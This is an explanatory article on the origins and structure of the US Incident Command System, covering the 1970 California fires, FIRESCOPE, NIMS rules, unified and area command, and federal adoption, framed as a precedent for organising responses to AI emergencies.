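# The Incident Command System and the question of a common command structure for AI emergencies

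## What problem was the Incident Command System built to solve?

The Incident Command System (ICS) is a standard structure of roles, terms and procedures for managing an emergency with people from several organisations. Fire agencies in southern California designed it in the 1970s, after two weeks of wildfires had overwhelmed their usual ways of working together, and from 2003 the US federal government required it for emergencies of every kind. Under ICS one person, the incident commander, is responsible for the overall response. Sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance work under the commander and grow or shrink with the emergency, so on a small fire one person may do several of these jobs. Everyone has one designated supervisor, as the U.S. Forest Service explains in *Incident Command System (ICS)*, and job titles stay the same whichever organisation someone works for. An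 emergency caused by an AI system would also involve companies, regulators and security agencies that have seldom worked together, and ICS is an obvious precedent for organising them.

An agency here is a public body with its own staff, budget and legal duties, such as a county fire department or the US Forest Service. Its jurisdiction is the area or kind of event it is legally responsible for. A wildfire can cross several jurisdictions in an afternoon, moving from a national forest to state land and then into a city, with a different agency responsible for each. Agencies lend each other crews and engines on request, a practice called mutual aid.

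California had a mutual aid system long before it had ICS. The state adopted its fire mutual aid plan in 1950, according to *History and Organization* (2014), a history from Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. The state, all 58 counties and nearly all cities have signed the master agreement, and crews sent under it take direction from the local fire chief who asked for them. That rule works well when one chief has one fire, but less well when a fire burns in several jurisdictions at once or dozens of chiefs want the same engines.

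### Thirteen days in 1970

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major wildland fires burned half a million acres in southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people, according to *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980). Chase had been assistant manager of FIRESCOPE, the research and development programme that produced ICS. Other counts differ. *California Aflame*, a 1971 state report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1970 — Sep 22-Oct 4, CA Wildfires (some arson), esp. Laguna Fire*, lists 773 fires, a much higher number because it includes small ones. It also reports almost 580,000 acres burned, 722 homes destroyed and $233 million in combined damage and firefighting costs. *The Incident Command System* (Cole, 2000) gives 885 homes destroyed.

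The first serious fire began in the north of the state, when a man lit dry grass in the hills behind Oakland. It burned down 36 homes in less than two hours. Within days the worst fires were in the south. The Laguna Fire, east of San Diego, started at 6.15 on the morning of 26 September, when power lines came down in a Santa Ana, a warm, dry autumn wind. It spread 30 miles in its first 24 hours. By the time crews stopped it on 3 October, it had burned 175,425 acres and killed eight civilians. The Wildland Firefighter Foundation's *Laguna Fire* (2023) lists 70 fire departments and agencies and 1,800 people who worked on it.

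Help was slow to arrive at first. According to Wildfire Today, a news site for firefighters, the dispatcher for the Cleveland National Forest reported that there were no organised crews to send because other large fires were already burning. Winds of 40 to 60 miles an hour ruled out aircraft. The fire was too large for one "fire boss", so by noon on the first day the managers had improvised a structure of three zones, each with its own boss, under a general headquarters.

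### What went wrong, and what did not

Chase puts the lack of central information first. No office had an accurate, current picture of all the fires in the region or of which crews were free, so each agency had to find out for itself. Chase says this made it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to set sensible priorities among requests for help. A chief who asked for ten engines had no way to know whether another chief forty miles away needed them more.

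Cole, an assistant chief in the state forestry department, recounts a story that has become part of fire service lore. Engines from northern California driving south on Interstate 5 passed engines from southern California driving north, all headed to fires hundreds of miles away when there were fires closer to home. Cole was writing thirty years later and relied on a 1987 federal monograph, so the story is better evidence of what firefighters remembered than of how often this happened. It does fit the fault that Chase reports, since a dispatcher who sees only the requests that reach one office will send engines to them even if another office has a nearer fire and no engines.

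Agencies on the firelines had trouble communicating. They used many different radio frequencies, which were overloaded with traffic. They also used different names for equipment and different "ten-codes", the number codes that stand for routine messages. State officials had known about the radio problem for years. According to Cal OES, the state's fire advisory board bought communications vehicles after a fire at Malibu in the 1950s, with radios that could reach nearly every fire organisation in California, and five were in service by October 1960. But in 1962 the Los Angeles fire chief reported communication problems at the Bel Air fire. The added radios had presumably helped, but they could not give departments a shared terminology.

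The agencies' organisation charts did not match either. Federal crews used the Large Fire Organization, which veterans of the Second World War had drawn up, with a fire boss at the top and a line boss and a plans chief below. Other departments had their own arrangements. *History of ICS*, an unofficial account by the consultancy EMSI, describes several agencies setting up separate command posts and camps for the same fire. The U.S. Forest Service adds that too many people reported to one supervisor and that lines of authority were unclear. It says the worst fault was probably that the objectives of the response were unclear or unstated.

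These problems arose even though the agencies were willing to help one another. Chase calls cooperation among federal, state, county and local fire services in 1970 "sound", and the official timeline in FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* reports that all agencies cooperated to the best of their ability. Both accounts come from inside the fire services, which had reasons to be polite about one another. But the presence of 70 departments and agencies at the Laguna Fire supports them, as does the fact that engine crews drove the length of the state on Interstate 5 to help strangers. The agencies lacked a shared picture of the fires, a way of choosing among them, and a common language once they arrived. Cole calls this "stovepipe" management, in which orders and information travelled up and down inside each agency but hardly at all between agencies.

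### FIRESCOPE

In 1971 a House subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research on fire command and control at Riverside, California, and Fort Collins, Colorado. At Riverside it mainly wanted airborne equipment that could detect and map fires and send the results straight to command centres. Forest Service researchers and the main southern Californian fire agencies then analysed the problem together and soon concluded that the agencies needed not only better maps but also a way to use the information jointly, in planning and in sharing out crews.

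The programme that followed was FIRESCOPE, short for Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies. It began in 1972 under the Forest Service's research station for the region. Its charter of March 1973 set the aim of a "quantum jump" in the ability of the region's fire agencies to coordinate their actions and allocate crews when several fires were burning at once. (FIRESCOPE's *A Record of Significant Decisions* (1981) attributes the phrase to Congress, but Chase cites the charter for it, and the subcommittee's language that Chase quotes is about aerial mapping.)

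Seven agencies were partners:

- the US Forest Service
- the California Department of Forestry
- the California Office of Emergency Services
- the Los Angeles City Fire Department
- the county fire departments of Los Angeles, Santa Barbara and Ventura

Only seven agencies had their own seats in the programme, although Southern California had 260 fire protection agencies, according to a history of the programme's computing from FIRESCOPE (1980). In 1980 the programme's board decided against expanding its membership, on the ground that the state emergency office represented the others.

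The contractors came largely from defence and aerospace research. Chase names the Aerospace Corporation, Mission Research Corporation, System Development Corporation and Stanford Research Institute, along with the University of California at Berkeley. System design cost $5 million between 1972 and 1977, all paid from Forest Service research funds, according to FIRESCOPE's *Past, Current and Future Directions* (1988).

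These firms brought systems design, a method that treats a problem and its possible solutions as one whole and tries to get the best performance from the whole, even if that means a less than ideal radio network or computer. Chase pointed out that an agency that took only the parts of FIRESCOPE it liked might therefore not get the expected benefit. He thought FIRESCOPE was probably the first practical use of the method on a major wildland fire problem. In 1974, before the system was built, Stanford Research Institute made a preliminary estimate that the full system could save more than 15 per cent of average yearly protection costs and fire losses.

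The designers split the work into two parts. The first, which became ICS, dealt with the scene of a single fire. The second, multiagency coordination, dealt with the work away from the scene of dividing scarce engines and crews among several fires and supporting the people who command them. FIRESCOPE gave this coordination a separate centre, with regional maps, weather data and a running record of each crew's location. According to EMSI's history, most of the early effort went into coordination, and the need for a common organisation at the scene was recognised only in 1972. The on-scene system was first called the Field Command Operations System and was renamed the Incident Command System in June 1974.

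Congress had asked for airborne fire mapping, but a good part of the programme's lasting value came from common terms and a common organisation chart. Chase admitted that these, along with common procedures, had not at first looked like radical innovations. By 1980 he thought they might be among the programme's more significant contributions, and they had cost little to put in place.

Accounts differ on how new ICS was. In an oral history at Northern Arizona University, H.R. "Doc" Smith recalled that when the federal agencies later switched from the Large Fire Organization to ICS, the jobs changed less than their names. The fire boss became the incident commander, and the line boss became the operations chief. Chase insisted that ICS differed from what any of the partners then had, chiefly in its method of organisation, its planning procedures and the information systems that supported them.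 Both accounts can be right, since a federal fire boss may have found the new job familiar even though federal and county firefighters had never before shared a name for it.

The partners had to be able to use ICS every day, even on small fires that a single agency handled alone, and this requirement shaped the design. Chase explains that if an agency kept its own system for ordinary work and saved ICS for disasters, its people would have to learn two systems and switch between them just as a fire was growing and neighbouring agencies were arriving. Robert Irwin, who managed FIRESCOPE from 1975, said that the system had to work for "a dumpster fire" as well as for a flood. EMSI takes the remark from Stambler and Barbera's *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems* (2011), a history that draws on interviews with people central to the programme.

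### Who gives the orders

Fire chiefs could join FIRESCOPE's common structure without having to take orders from another agency's chief. Unless an agency expressly agreed otherwise, it kept its legal responsibility and "full command authority" within its own jurisdiction at all times. Crews on loan generally stayed under their own supervisors, who took direction from the agency responsible for the fire.

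This is in tension with what Chase calls the key element of the system, the rule that each incident has only one ICS organisation, however many agencies take part. The designers reconciled the two by letting agencies fill a post jointly. When a fire burned in two jurisdictions, each could keep its own incident commander, and the commanders and their staffs would plan the operation together at a shared command post. The chiefs thus kept the right to command in their own jurisdictions but gave up their separate plans and vocabularies.

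The coordination centre had even less power, with no operational authority of its own, and served as an extension of the agencies' dispatch offices. Irwin recalled that after Vice President Walter Mondale visited a rudimentary version in 1980, five Army colonels came to see what had impressed him. They could not believe that the operation ran on a process and a set of forms, and each took Irwin aside to ask who was really in charge.

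### An agreement, up to a point

The agencies' representatives worked through committees, and FIRESCOPE's list of decisions shows slow progress. The first technical team, in 1973, included both agency staff and contractors. In January 1974 the membership changed to the fire agencies and the state emergency office, and that June the members signed an agreement on the outline of multiagency coordination. In June 1975 the agencies accepted a set of objectives for the system. In August they accepted the term "strike team" for a group, such as five engines, that works as one unit. California had been stationing its state-owned engines in groups of five, to work under one commander, since 1952, 23 years before all the partners agreed on a name for the practice.

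Even the rules for reaching decisions were in dispute. The partners accepted a first draft in September 1975, but the board rejected the third version in 1977 and ordered a sixth in 1979.

The programme had set out to achieve consensus among the partners, but Chase writes that consensus "remained an elusive goal". The partners could not agree on the layout of the communication system or on standards for data processing. The agencies also played a smaller part than the researchers had hoped in deciding how well the system should perform. Where the partners disagreed, the researchers chose what they judged would come closest to the programme's purpose and still meet the agencies' needs. Chase did not claim that every partner had endorsed every part of the result. The programme also did not receive the funds to build the whole system during the five-year research phase, and in June 1976 it cut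 back its research product to a series of performance specifications.

The partners did agree on the basic concept and, in 1976, on the common terms and procedures of ICS, which they then began to test on a limited scale. They still disagreed mostly about the expensive parts, which would have tied each agency to particular radios and computers. The revised charter (FIRESCOPE, 1980) put great weight on "ownership" by the agencies that would use the system, and left nearly all decisions to groups drawn from several agencies and levels of government. The Forest Service supplied most of the early money, but it could not order a county fire department to rename its officers, so each partner had to be persuaded. The federal requirement came 27 years after the 1976 agreement and applied mostly to agencies that had taken no part in the bargaining.

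## How does the Incident Command System work?

The rules for ICS are part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the US national doctrine for managing emergencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published NIMS in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017, according to its *Course Introduction*. The 2017 edition is in force, and the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* cites the statute that requires the department to follow it.

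NIMS applies to incidents of every size, from a traffic accident to a major disaster, and its definition of an incident includes planned events such as a county fair. The vast majority of incidents are small. ICS is the part of NIMS that covers work at the scene, and other parts cover the offices elsewhere that support that work.

### Command and the four sections

The designers of ICS began by identifying the jobs that someone has to do in any emergency. FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) lists five: command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. Every incident involves all five, even if nobody at the scene holds the matching title. Supervisors keep any job they have not delegated, so an incident commander who has not appointed a planning chief has to do the planning.

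An agency administrator, the senior official responsible for the jurisdiction, gives the commander authority and sets the overall aims and limits of the response. The commander turns these into detailed objectives and a strategy. According to FEMA, the commander of a large incident manages the organisation rather than the incident itself. A commander with a hundred fire engines, for example, has to delegate decisions about where the hoses go, which a fire captain with one engine would make personally.

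Three officers, known as the command staff, report directly to the commander. The safety officer watches for dangers to the responders and can stop work that puts them at immediate risk. The public information officer prepares statements for the press and the public, which the commander clears before release. The liaison officer is the point of contact for other organisations. These include "assisting" agencies, which send people or equipment for the response itself, and "cooperating" agencies, such as a charity that feeds evacuees, which help in other ways.

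Four sections, each led by a chief, do the rest of the work. Operations chooses the tactics and directs everyone who carries them out. Chase calls it the Suppression and Rescue Section in FIRESCOPE's original design, a name that would have suited few organisations outside the fire services. Planning collects information about the incident, tracks crews and equipment, runs the planning meetings and writes the plan. It also keeps the records and works out how to send people home in an orderly way.

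Logistics obtains what the responders need, including radios, fuel, meals, sleeping quarters and medical care. It does this only for responders, while operations provides food and medical care to people harmed by the emergency, since helping them is part of the response. Finance and administration records working hours, manages contracts and leases, handles claims for injury or damage, and adds up the costs. On a large incident the money may come from several sources, which the section has to account for separately.

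The system also has an optional intelligence and investigations function for incidents such as a terrorist attack or a disease outbreak, where finding the cause is part of the response. The commander can place it within planning, within operations, on the command staff or in its own section. According to its *National Qualification System*, FEMA has also prepared guidance on fitting communications, information technology and cybersecurity into the structure.

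Below the chiefs, the structure has several levels, and the person in charge at each level has a fixed title.

| Level | What it covers | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Section | One major function, such as logistics | Chief |
| Branch | A large part of a section, by area or by type of work | Director |
| Division | All operations in one area, such as the north bank of a river | Supervisor |
| Group | One type of work, such as traffic control | Supervisor |
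| Unit | One task in planning, logistics or finance | Leader |
| Strike team | Several crews or vehicles of the same kind | Leader |
| Task force | A mixture of crews or vehicles with one mission | Leader |
| Single resource | One crew, vehicle or person | Boss or leader |

These titles replace the ones people hold in their own agencies. A police lieutenant and a county engineer may not know how their ranks compare, but if one is a branch director and the other a division supervisor in that branch, both know that the supervisor reports to the director. The titles also make it easier to ask for the right person, because each has a standard job description and a minimum qualification.

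### The working rules

NIMS lists fourteen "management characteristics", most of which are rules for avoiding particular kinds of confusion. Several correspond closely to the faults that fire agencies found in 1970.

Under the rule on common terminology, responders use plain English on the radio instead of number codes. FEMA's *Lesson 3*, part of an online course on NIMS, explains that functions, equipment and facilities also have standard names. For instance, a "staging area" is always a temporary place where crews wait for an assignment. A manager there logs them in and sends them out when the operations chief asks.

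One department's "engine" may carry far more water than another's, so someone ordering equipment from a stranger needs to specify more than its name. A system called resource typing gives each item a kind, which is what it is, and a type, which is its minimum capability. Type depends on size, power and capacity for equipment, and on experience and qualifications for people and teams. A chief who orders five Type 1 engines therefore knows the least that each can do, whoever owns them. For individuals, a position task book records that a person has performed the tasks of a given job, and a separate credentialing process verifies the person's identity and skills.

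Each person at the incident reports to only one supervisor, a rule known as unity of command. The rule is meant to prevent conflicting instructions, a particular risk when a crew has both a boss at home and a boss at the scene. A police or fire department may run its own operations centre to support the people it has sent, but FEMA warns that the centre must not interfere with the chain of command at the incident. FEMA's *Interconnectivity of NIMS Command and Coordination Structures* puts borrowed resources under the control of the incident commander. A borrowed crew can still stay together under its own captain.

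In 1970, too many people reported to one supervisor. NIMS sets the span of control at three to seven subordinates, with five as the optimum, but FEMA's *NIMS Management* calls five a guideline and leaves the actual number to the judgment of those in charge. A supervisor might manage more than seven people doing a simple task in one car park, and fewer than five spread along a dangerous ridge. When the number gets too large, the supervisor can appoint subordinate supervisors or move some people to another part of the organisation.

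Span of control also largely determines how the structure grows and shrinks. The commander fills a post only when the work requires it, and closes it when the work is done. The commander at a shed fire needs no logistics section, since one officer can order whatever is missing over the radio. If the fire spreads to a warehouse and then to the next street, the commander can add posts one at a time without changing the jobs of the people already there.

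Under management by objectives, the commander has to state specific, measurable objectives for the response. "Keep the fire west of the highway until six this evening" qualifies because at six anyone can see whether the crews have succeeded, while "control the fire" is too vague. Responders then record the results against the objectives and use those results to set the next objectives.

Command often changes hands during an incident. The first commander is usually the first person to arrive who has the authority to take charge, and someone more senior or experienced may take over as the incident grows. Local commanders may later be replaced by an incident management team, a group of qualified people with assigned roles who train together and can take over a response as a unit. At each transfer, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, and everyone at the incident learns of the change,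 because some crews might otherwise keep taking orders from the former commander.

Under NIMS, volunteers and neighbouring departments should wait to set out for a disaster until someone with authority asks for them, because people who turn up unrequested overburden the commander and are hard to account for. Responders must check in on arrival, and they then get a briefing from their supervisor and keep a log of what they do. Check-in lets the planning section know who is at the incident, which makes the response more efficient and also safer, because supervisors can search for a missing crew only if someone knows it was there.

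Chase describes how FIRESCOPE meant to keep this record in the 1970s. Staff would write each crew's identity on a card and put it in a rack, using colours to show its type, status (active, available or out of service), location or assignment. A computer would do the same job on large fires. Chase recommended cards only for small and medium fires and as a backup, because staff could not fill in and find cards fast enough under a heavy load, when the record was most needed.

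### One planning cycle

Responders apply these rules through the incident action plan, which sets out the objectives and assignments for the next operational period. In the first minutes of an emergency, the plan may be only a few spoken sentences. A written plan becomes more important when the incident will last beyond one operational period, grows more complex or involves several agencies. Any plan, spoken or written, should state what the responders want to do, who will do it, how they will communicate and what happens if one of them is hurt.

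Trainers draw the process as a letter P. The stem is the first response, which happens once, and the loop is the cycle that repeats in every operational period. FEMA teaches both an all-hazards version and a US Coast Guard version, but the main steps are similar.

Suppose that a fire has 12-hour operational periods, with shifts starting at six in the morning and six in the evening. While the day shift works from its own plan, the staff prepare the plan for the night. The meetings for the night plan might run like this:

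1. Around noon the commander looks at the day's progress and sets or revises the objectives for the night, within the limits that the agency administrator has laid down.
2. The operations chief works out tactics to meet those objectives, with help from planning, logistics and the safety officer. They list the crews and equipment that each task needs and compare the list with what they already have. Logistics starts to order whatever is missing.
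3. At a planning meeting in mid-afternoon, the operations chief presents the proposal to the commander and the other chiefs and officers. This is the time for the logistics chief to say that the extra radios will not arrive before midnight, or for the safety officer to object to a road as an escape route.
4. The planning section puts the assignments, radio frequencies, medical arrangements and safety messages into one document, and the commander approves it.
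5. Shortly before six, the supervisors of the night shift attend a briefing on the plan. They then brief their own crews.
6. The night shift carries out the plan, while the operations chief makes changes as conditions require. The planning section records what happens, and its record is the starting point for the next day's plan, on which other staff are already working.

The meetings take time, so the plan that takes effect at six in the evening is based largely on what the staff knew in the early afternoon. When a fire behaves roughly as forecast, the delay is worth accepting to get a plan that every section has agreed to support. When conditions change within minutes, more depends on the operations chief and field supervisors, who must adjust the tactics while keeping to the objectives.

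### Single, unified and area command

A single incident commander usually has overall responsibility when an incident falls within one jurisdiction and one agency clearly has the main responsibility. Other agencies may send hundreds of people, but they do not share command.

Unified command is used when several organisations have primary authority over an incident. FEMA gives the example of an oil tanker that hits a pier and leaks a large amount of crude oil into a port. The members of the unified command could be the US Coast Guard, the state environmental department, a city representative for fire, police and port matters, and the ship's owner. They do the incident commander's job together, with one set of objectives and one staff. There is only one operations chief, so a crew on the pier does not receive four sets of orders. Each organisation keeps its own legal authority.

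The ship's owner is a member because the owner is the "responsible party" for the spill and is taking part in the response. A private company can therefore share in command because it is responsible for the incident, but not merely because it owns useful equipment. FEMA's second example is a shooting at a high school. Command there could include the principal or the school district, which is responsible for the students and for reuniting them with their parents. The FBI would join if the shooting turned out to be terrorism.

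FEMA expects a member of unified command to have legal authority or functional responsibility for the incident, to be in charge of a major part of the response, and to have an area of responsibility that the incident significantly affects. An agency that has only lent five engines would not qualify and would deal with the liaison officer instead. These tests keep the group small, which matters because no member outranks the others. The members have to agree on the objectives before their staff can plan anything, and a group of four will presumably agree sooner than a group of twenty.

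Area command oversees several incidents, each with its own incident commander or unified command. Three large fires in one national forest might come under one area commander, who would set priorities among them, settle conflicts between their commanders and decide which fire gets scarce helicopters. The three commanders would still direct the response to their own fires. An area command can also be unified if the fires are in several jurisdictions.

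### Coordination away from the scene

An area commander can give orders to incident commanders, but most of the bodies that support incident commanders from a distance cannot. This separation between command and coordination goes back to how FIRESCOPE divided its work. NIMS defines command as directing, ordering or controlling under explicit legal or delegated authority. Coordination means getting the different parts of a complex activity to work together.

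Most of the daily support comes from an emergency operations centre, where staff from several agencies exchange information, find resources and keep public services going. According to FEMA's *NIMS Command and Coordination Structures*, local responders usually manage the incident with ICS first, and if it is large or complex, operations centres open elsewhere to support them.

Harder choices go to a multiagency coordination group, or MAC group, made up of the heads of the agencies concerned or their representatives. Suppose that two fires each request ten strike teams and only twelve are free. Each commander sees only one fire, so the two lack the evidence to settle this well between themselves. The MAC group compares the threat to lives and property at both fires and might send eight teams to one and four to the other. Each incident commander then decides where to use the teams that arrive.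 The group would have no allocation to make if twenty teams were free, and FEMA says that the group normally sets policy only when existing policy is missing or does not fit the problem.

A group of this kind depends on accurate information from the whole region, which the agencies lacked in 1970. In FIRESCOPE's design, as Chase describes it, requests for help went through one regional centre unless local agreements already covered them. The centre's staff knew how busy each agency was, so they could look for the nearest free crew. This would have directly addressed the problem of engines passing each other on Interstate 5.

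Command and coordination overlap somewhat in practice. An operations centre may take over shelters or the distribution of supplies so that the incident commander can concentrate on the scene. In a snow emergency there may be no incident command, and the operations centre may direct the snowploughs itself. FEMA's description of MAC groups is also somewhat loose, since it says that they do not perform command functions but do provide "guidance and direction" to incident commanders. A new commander might not recognise, as an experienced one probably would, when guidance from a group of agency heads is really an order.

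Public statements need coordination too, because a sheriff and a mayor who give different evacuation advice can do harm. Under NIMS, the agencies' public information officers work through a joint information system, often from one shared office. Each agency can still speak about its own policies and programmes, but it is supposed to coordinate those statements with the shared office.

### A worked example

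When a grass fire starts at the edge of a town, the first engine might arrive with four people, and its captain becomes the incident commander. The captain also handles operations, planning, logistics and finance, though most of this work takes only a few decisions and a radio call. FEMA grades incidents by complexity, from Type 5 (least) to Type 1 (most), and this fire is a Type 5 if the crew can put it out in an hour or two.

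The wind rises, and four more engines come. A battalion chief arrives, gets a briefing from the captain and takes command. There are now 20 people at the fire, but only the five officers in charge of the engines report to the chief.

By evening there are 25 engines and 100 people. The chief cannot supervise 25 engine officers, so the engines form five strike teams of five engines and 20 people each, the size FEMA uses as its example. The fire will last at least another day, which makes it roughly a Type 3 incident, and it now needs a written plan. The commander appoints chiefs for operations, planning and logistics, and the five strike team leaders report to the operations chief.

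Two days later the fire has 125 engines with 500 people on them. The operations chief divides the area into five divisions. Each division supervisor has five strike team leaders, who each lead five engines. In all, 31 people supervise the engines: the operations chief, five division supervisors and 25 strike team leaders. With all four section chiefs and all three command staff officers in place, the commander directly supervises seven people, which is the top of the recommended range and does not change as more engines arrive.

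If the fire kept growing, the operations chief could add a level of five branches above the divisions. With the same span of five, there would be 5 branches, 25 divisions, 125 strike teams and 625 engines, enough for 2,500 people. In general, a span of control of *s* over *k* levels covers *s*<sup>*k*</sup> units, so each new level multiplies capacity by *s* but adds only one step to the path of an order.

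Span of control matters a good deal at this size. The table compares the two ends of the recommended range with the optimum for the same 625 engines. The counts cover the operations chief and everyone between the chief and the engines.

| Span of control | Steps from operations chief to engine | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 315 |
| 5 | 4 | 156 |
| 7 | 4 | 106 |

A span of three would take about twice as many supervisors as a span of five, and an order would pass through two more people. A span of seven would take 50 fewer supervisors than a span of five, but an order would still pass through the same number of people. Real fires are never this regular, because divisions differ in size and terrain and strike teams may lose an engine. The figures also leave out everyone in planning, logistics and finance.

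The crews may also come from many agencies, which have to coordinate with one another. If 20 agencies each dealt directly with all the others, there would be 20 × 19 ÷ 2, or 190, channels. If each agency instead sent a representative to the liaison officer at one command post, there would be 20. A twenty-first agency would add 20 channels to the pairwise arrangement but only one to the command post. For the 70 fire departments and agencies at the Laguna Fire, the totals would be 2,415 and 70.

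Twenty contacts are still a lot for one liaison officer. The span-of-control limit does not strictly apply, because the representatives are not the officer's subordinates, but four assistants with five agencies each would keep the load reasonable. The comparison also exaggerates the difference somewhat, since not all 20 agencies would need to talk to one another, and under ICS neighbouring crews can exchange information directly as long as their orders come through the chain of command.

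The command post is also a single point of failure. If it lost its radios and telephones, all 20 agencies would lose their link to the commander at once, and they would have to rely on the last plan they had received and whatever they could arrange with their neighbours. In the pairwise arrangement, if one agency dropped out, the other 19 would still have 171 channels among them.

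## How did an agreement among fire agencies become a national requirement?

ICS spread among fire agencies for ten years before any federal law required it. The southern Californian partners agreed on its terms and procedures in 1976. According to FIRESCOPE's timeline, in 1978 they used parts of the system successfully on several wildland fires and began to apply it to fires in cities. The Los Angeles Fire Department formally adopted ICS that year, and the state forestry department, the state emergency office and the other partners followed in 1980. By 1981 the major fire agencies of southern California were using it widely, and increasingly for emergencies other than fires.

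Another committee of users, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, took ICS beyond California. Federal and state agencies had set up the group in the 1970s to coordinate their fire programmes. In 1980 it studied whether ICS would suit the whole country, and in 1981 it decided to develop a national version. The Forest Service gave its California region until 1983 to introduce ICS and the rest of the service until 1985.

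The partners revised all their documents in 1982 to fit the national version, the National Interagency Incident Management System (NIIMS). NIIMS was FIRESCOPE's ICS with fairly minor changes to terms, organisation and procedures that made it easier to adapt to floods, earthquakes, chemical spills and aircraft crashes. Fire departments already had to respond to these, but the designers still had to write down most of the procedures for hazards other than fire.

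Australian fire agencies adapted ICS in the 1980s as the Australasian Inter-Service Incident Management System, and New Zealand's emergency services introduced their own version, the Coordinated Incident Management System, in 1998. More than 20 countries had adopted ICS by 2017, according to USDA's *How the Forest Service Helped Shape our Nation's Disaster Preparedness Framework* (2017).

### The first legal requirements

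The first federal requirement to use ICS covered only hazardous-materials emergencies. In its 1986 amendments to the Superfund law on toxic waste, Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, to write rules to protect the workers involved. Those rules, issued in 1989, require the senior official at such an emergency to take charge through an incident command system. StatPearls, a medical reference work, is less exact and describes the amendments themselves as requiring ICS at every hazardous-materials incident. Under the 1989 rules, a fire department in Ohio that had played no part in FIRESCOPE had to use ICS for a leaking chlorine tank, but could still manage a house fire in its own way.

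California went further after October 1991, when a fire in the Oakland Hills killed 25 people and destroyed about 3,000 homes. Some crews from other cities could not connect their hoses to Oakland's hydrants, which had couplings of a different size. The next year the legislature created the Standardized Emergency Management System, which combines ICS with mutual aid and multiagency coordination for all kinds of emergencies. State agencies must use it, and so must local governments that want the state to reimburse their staff costs after a disaster.

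This gave cities and counties a financial reason to adopt ICS while formally leaving the choice to them. But a county that ignored the system would lose no money until it had a disaster and asked the state for reimbursement.

### Directive 5

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 brought police, firefighters, medical staff, federal investigators and the military into the same responses, and the federal government began looking for a single system for all of them. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (Bush, 2003) ordered the new Secretary of Homeland Security to create NIMS as a consistent national approach to incidents "regardless of cause, size, or complexity". NIMS had to include ICS, unified command and multiagency coordination, along with training, qualifications and ways of classifying resources.

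Bush ordered federal agencies to adopt NIMS, use it in their own work and when helping state or local bodies, and submit a plan for doing so by August 2003. The federal government generally cannot order state and local officials to carry out a federal programme, so Bush instead required federal agencies to make adoption of NIMS a condition of preparedness aid from fiscal year 2005, "to the extent permitted by law". This aid pays for planning, equipment, training and exercises before a disaster, so the condition applied every year, even in counties that had no disaster.

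The directive preserved part of the Californian fire chiefs' agreement. Agencies kept their existing legal authority, and state and local governments generally kept initial responsibility for managing incidents. The Secretary of Defense kept command of any military forces sent to help.

The department published NIMS in March 2004. That July the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president had set up to investigate the attacks, recommended that emergency agencies nationwide adopt ICS and use unified command when several agencies or jurisdictions were involved. It also supported making federal money conditional on both. The directive was already 17 months old, so the commission was giving bipartisan backing to an existing policy.

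State and local governments had a little longer to comply than the directive suggests. Jensen (2011), who studies emergency management at North Dakota State University, said in *Just How Standard is the NIMS Standard?*, a public talk on her research, that compliance was voluntary in 2005 and became a condition of preparedness funding in 2006. She said the federal plan assumed, among other things, that the system would work as designed, that everyone would support it, and that it would suit every place and situation equally well.

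### Later editions and the position in 2026

FEMA has softened and clarified the requirement over time but has not withdrawn it. Jensen says that the 2008 edition changed the tone and some of the substance, making it clearer that different levels of government would work together on NIMS and had choices to make. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that FEMA released another edition in October 2017 after reviewing more than 3,000 comments. That edition clarified how organisations qualify, certify and credential their people. In 2018 FEMA revised its list of what state and local governments should do to implement NIMS, for the first time since 2009, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities.

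The grant money behind the requirement has become less certain. Riecker, who writes a blog for emergency managers, pointed out in *Cutting Grant Funds Cuts National Practices* (2025) that grant rules had long supported national standards, including NIMS, and expected significant cuts to preparedness grants. Smaller grants would weaken the incentive to comply, particularly for counties that already receive little.

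The requirement was still in place in 2026. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Incident Management System (NIMS)* (2026), a notice for a single award of $3 million, requires recipients to adopt and implement NIMS. The Department of the Interior set minimum NIMS training for staff who may take part in incidents or special events. In May the FEMA Review Council, which President Trump had created to recommend changes to the agency, published its report. Its recommendations would keep the NIMS standards, according to a summary by NSDA (2026), an association of special-purpose local governments. FEMA (2026) took public comments on the report until 8 June.

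### Who checks

States and counties mostly report on their own compliance. When Jensen did her research, county emergency managers rated their county's progress in an online tool. Jensen and Youngs, in *Explaining National Incident Management System (NIMS) Implementation Behavior*, call this a conflict of interest, because the people filling in the form stood to lose money if they reported poor compliance. The states owned the county ratings and sent the federal government summaries, and researchers could not readily see the results.

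FEMA's introductory courses on ICS and NIMS are free and online, take a few hours each and end in a multiple-choice test. A public works director can learn from them what a staging area is and who reports to whom. Certificates are easy to count, but they do not show whether the director and the sheriff could share a command post in an emergency. Jensen also found that classes tended to concentrate on ICS and neglect the rest of NIMS, so people in operations centres and outside the emergency services were less sure of their roles.

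Hospitals face a stricter test because, as Jensen explains, they must comply to keep their accreditation, and inspectors visit in person to see what they are doing. The few studies of hospitals found much higher compliance than she found in counties, but they looked only at ICS, which is a smaller task than the whole of NIMS.

The federal government can also attach tougher conditions to the same kind of grant. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) offers $1.064 billion, but FEMA withholds 20 per cent of each award, about $213 million in total, until the recipient proves that it has met a set of election-security requirements and DHS verifies the proof. Some of those requirements, such as a plan to replace voting equipment, are fairly easy to document. Proving that a county uses ICS on ordinary days would be harder, because someone would have to observe its work in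 person.

### What county managers reported

The main national evidence comes from a survey of county emergency managers in early 2010, four years after NIMS became a condition of funding. Jensen's *The Current NIMS Implementation Behavior of United States Counties* reports that managers from 355 randomly selected counties took part. Jensen and Youngs give a participation rate of 37 per cent, which implies that about 960 of the country's 3,066 counties received the survey. The replies came from 46 states, and the margin of error was about five percentage points.

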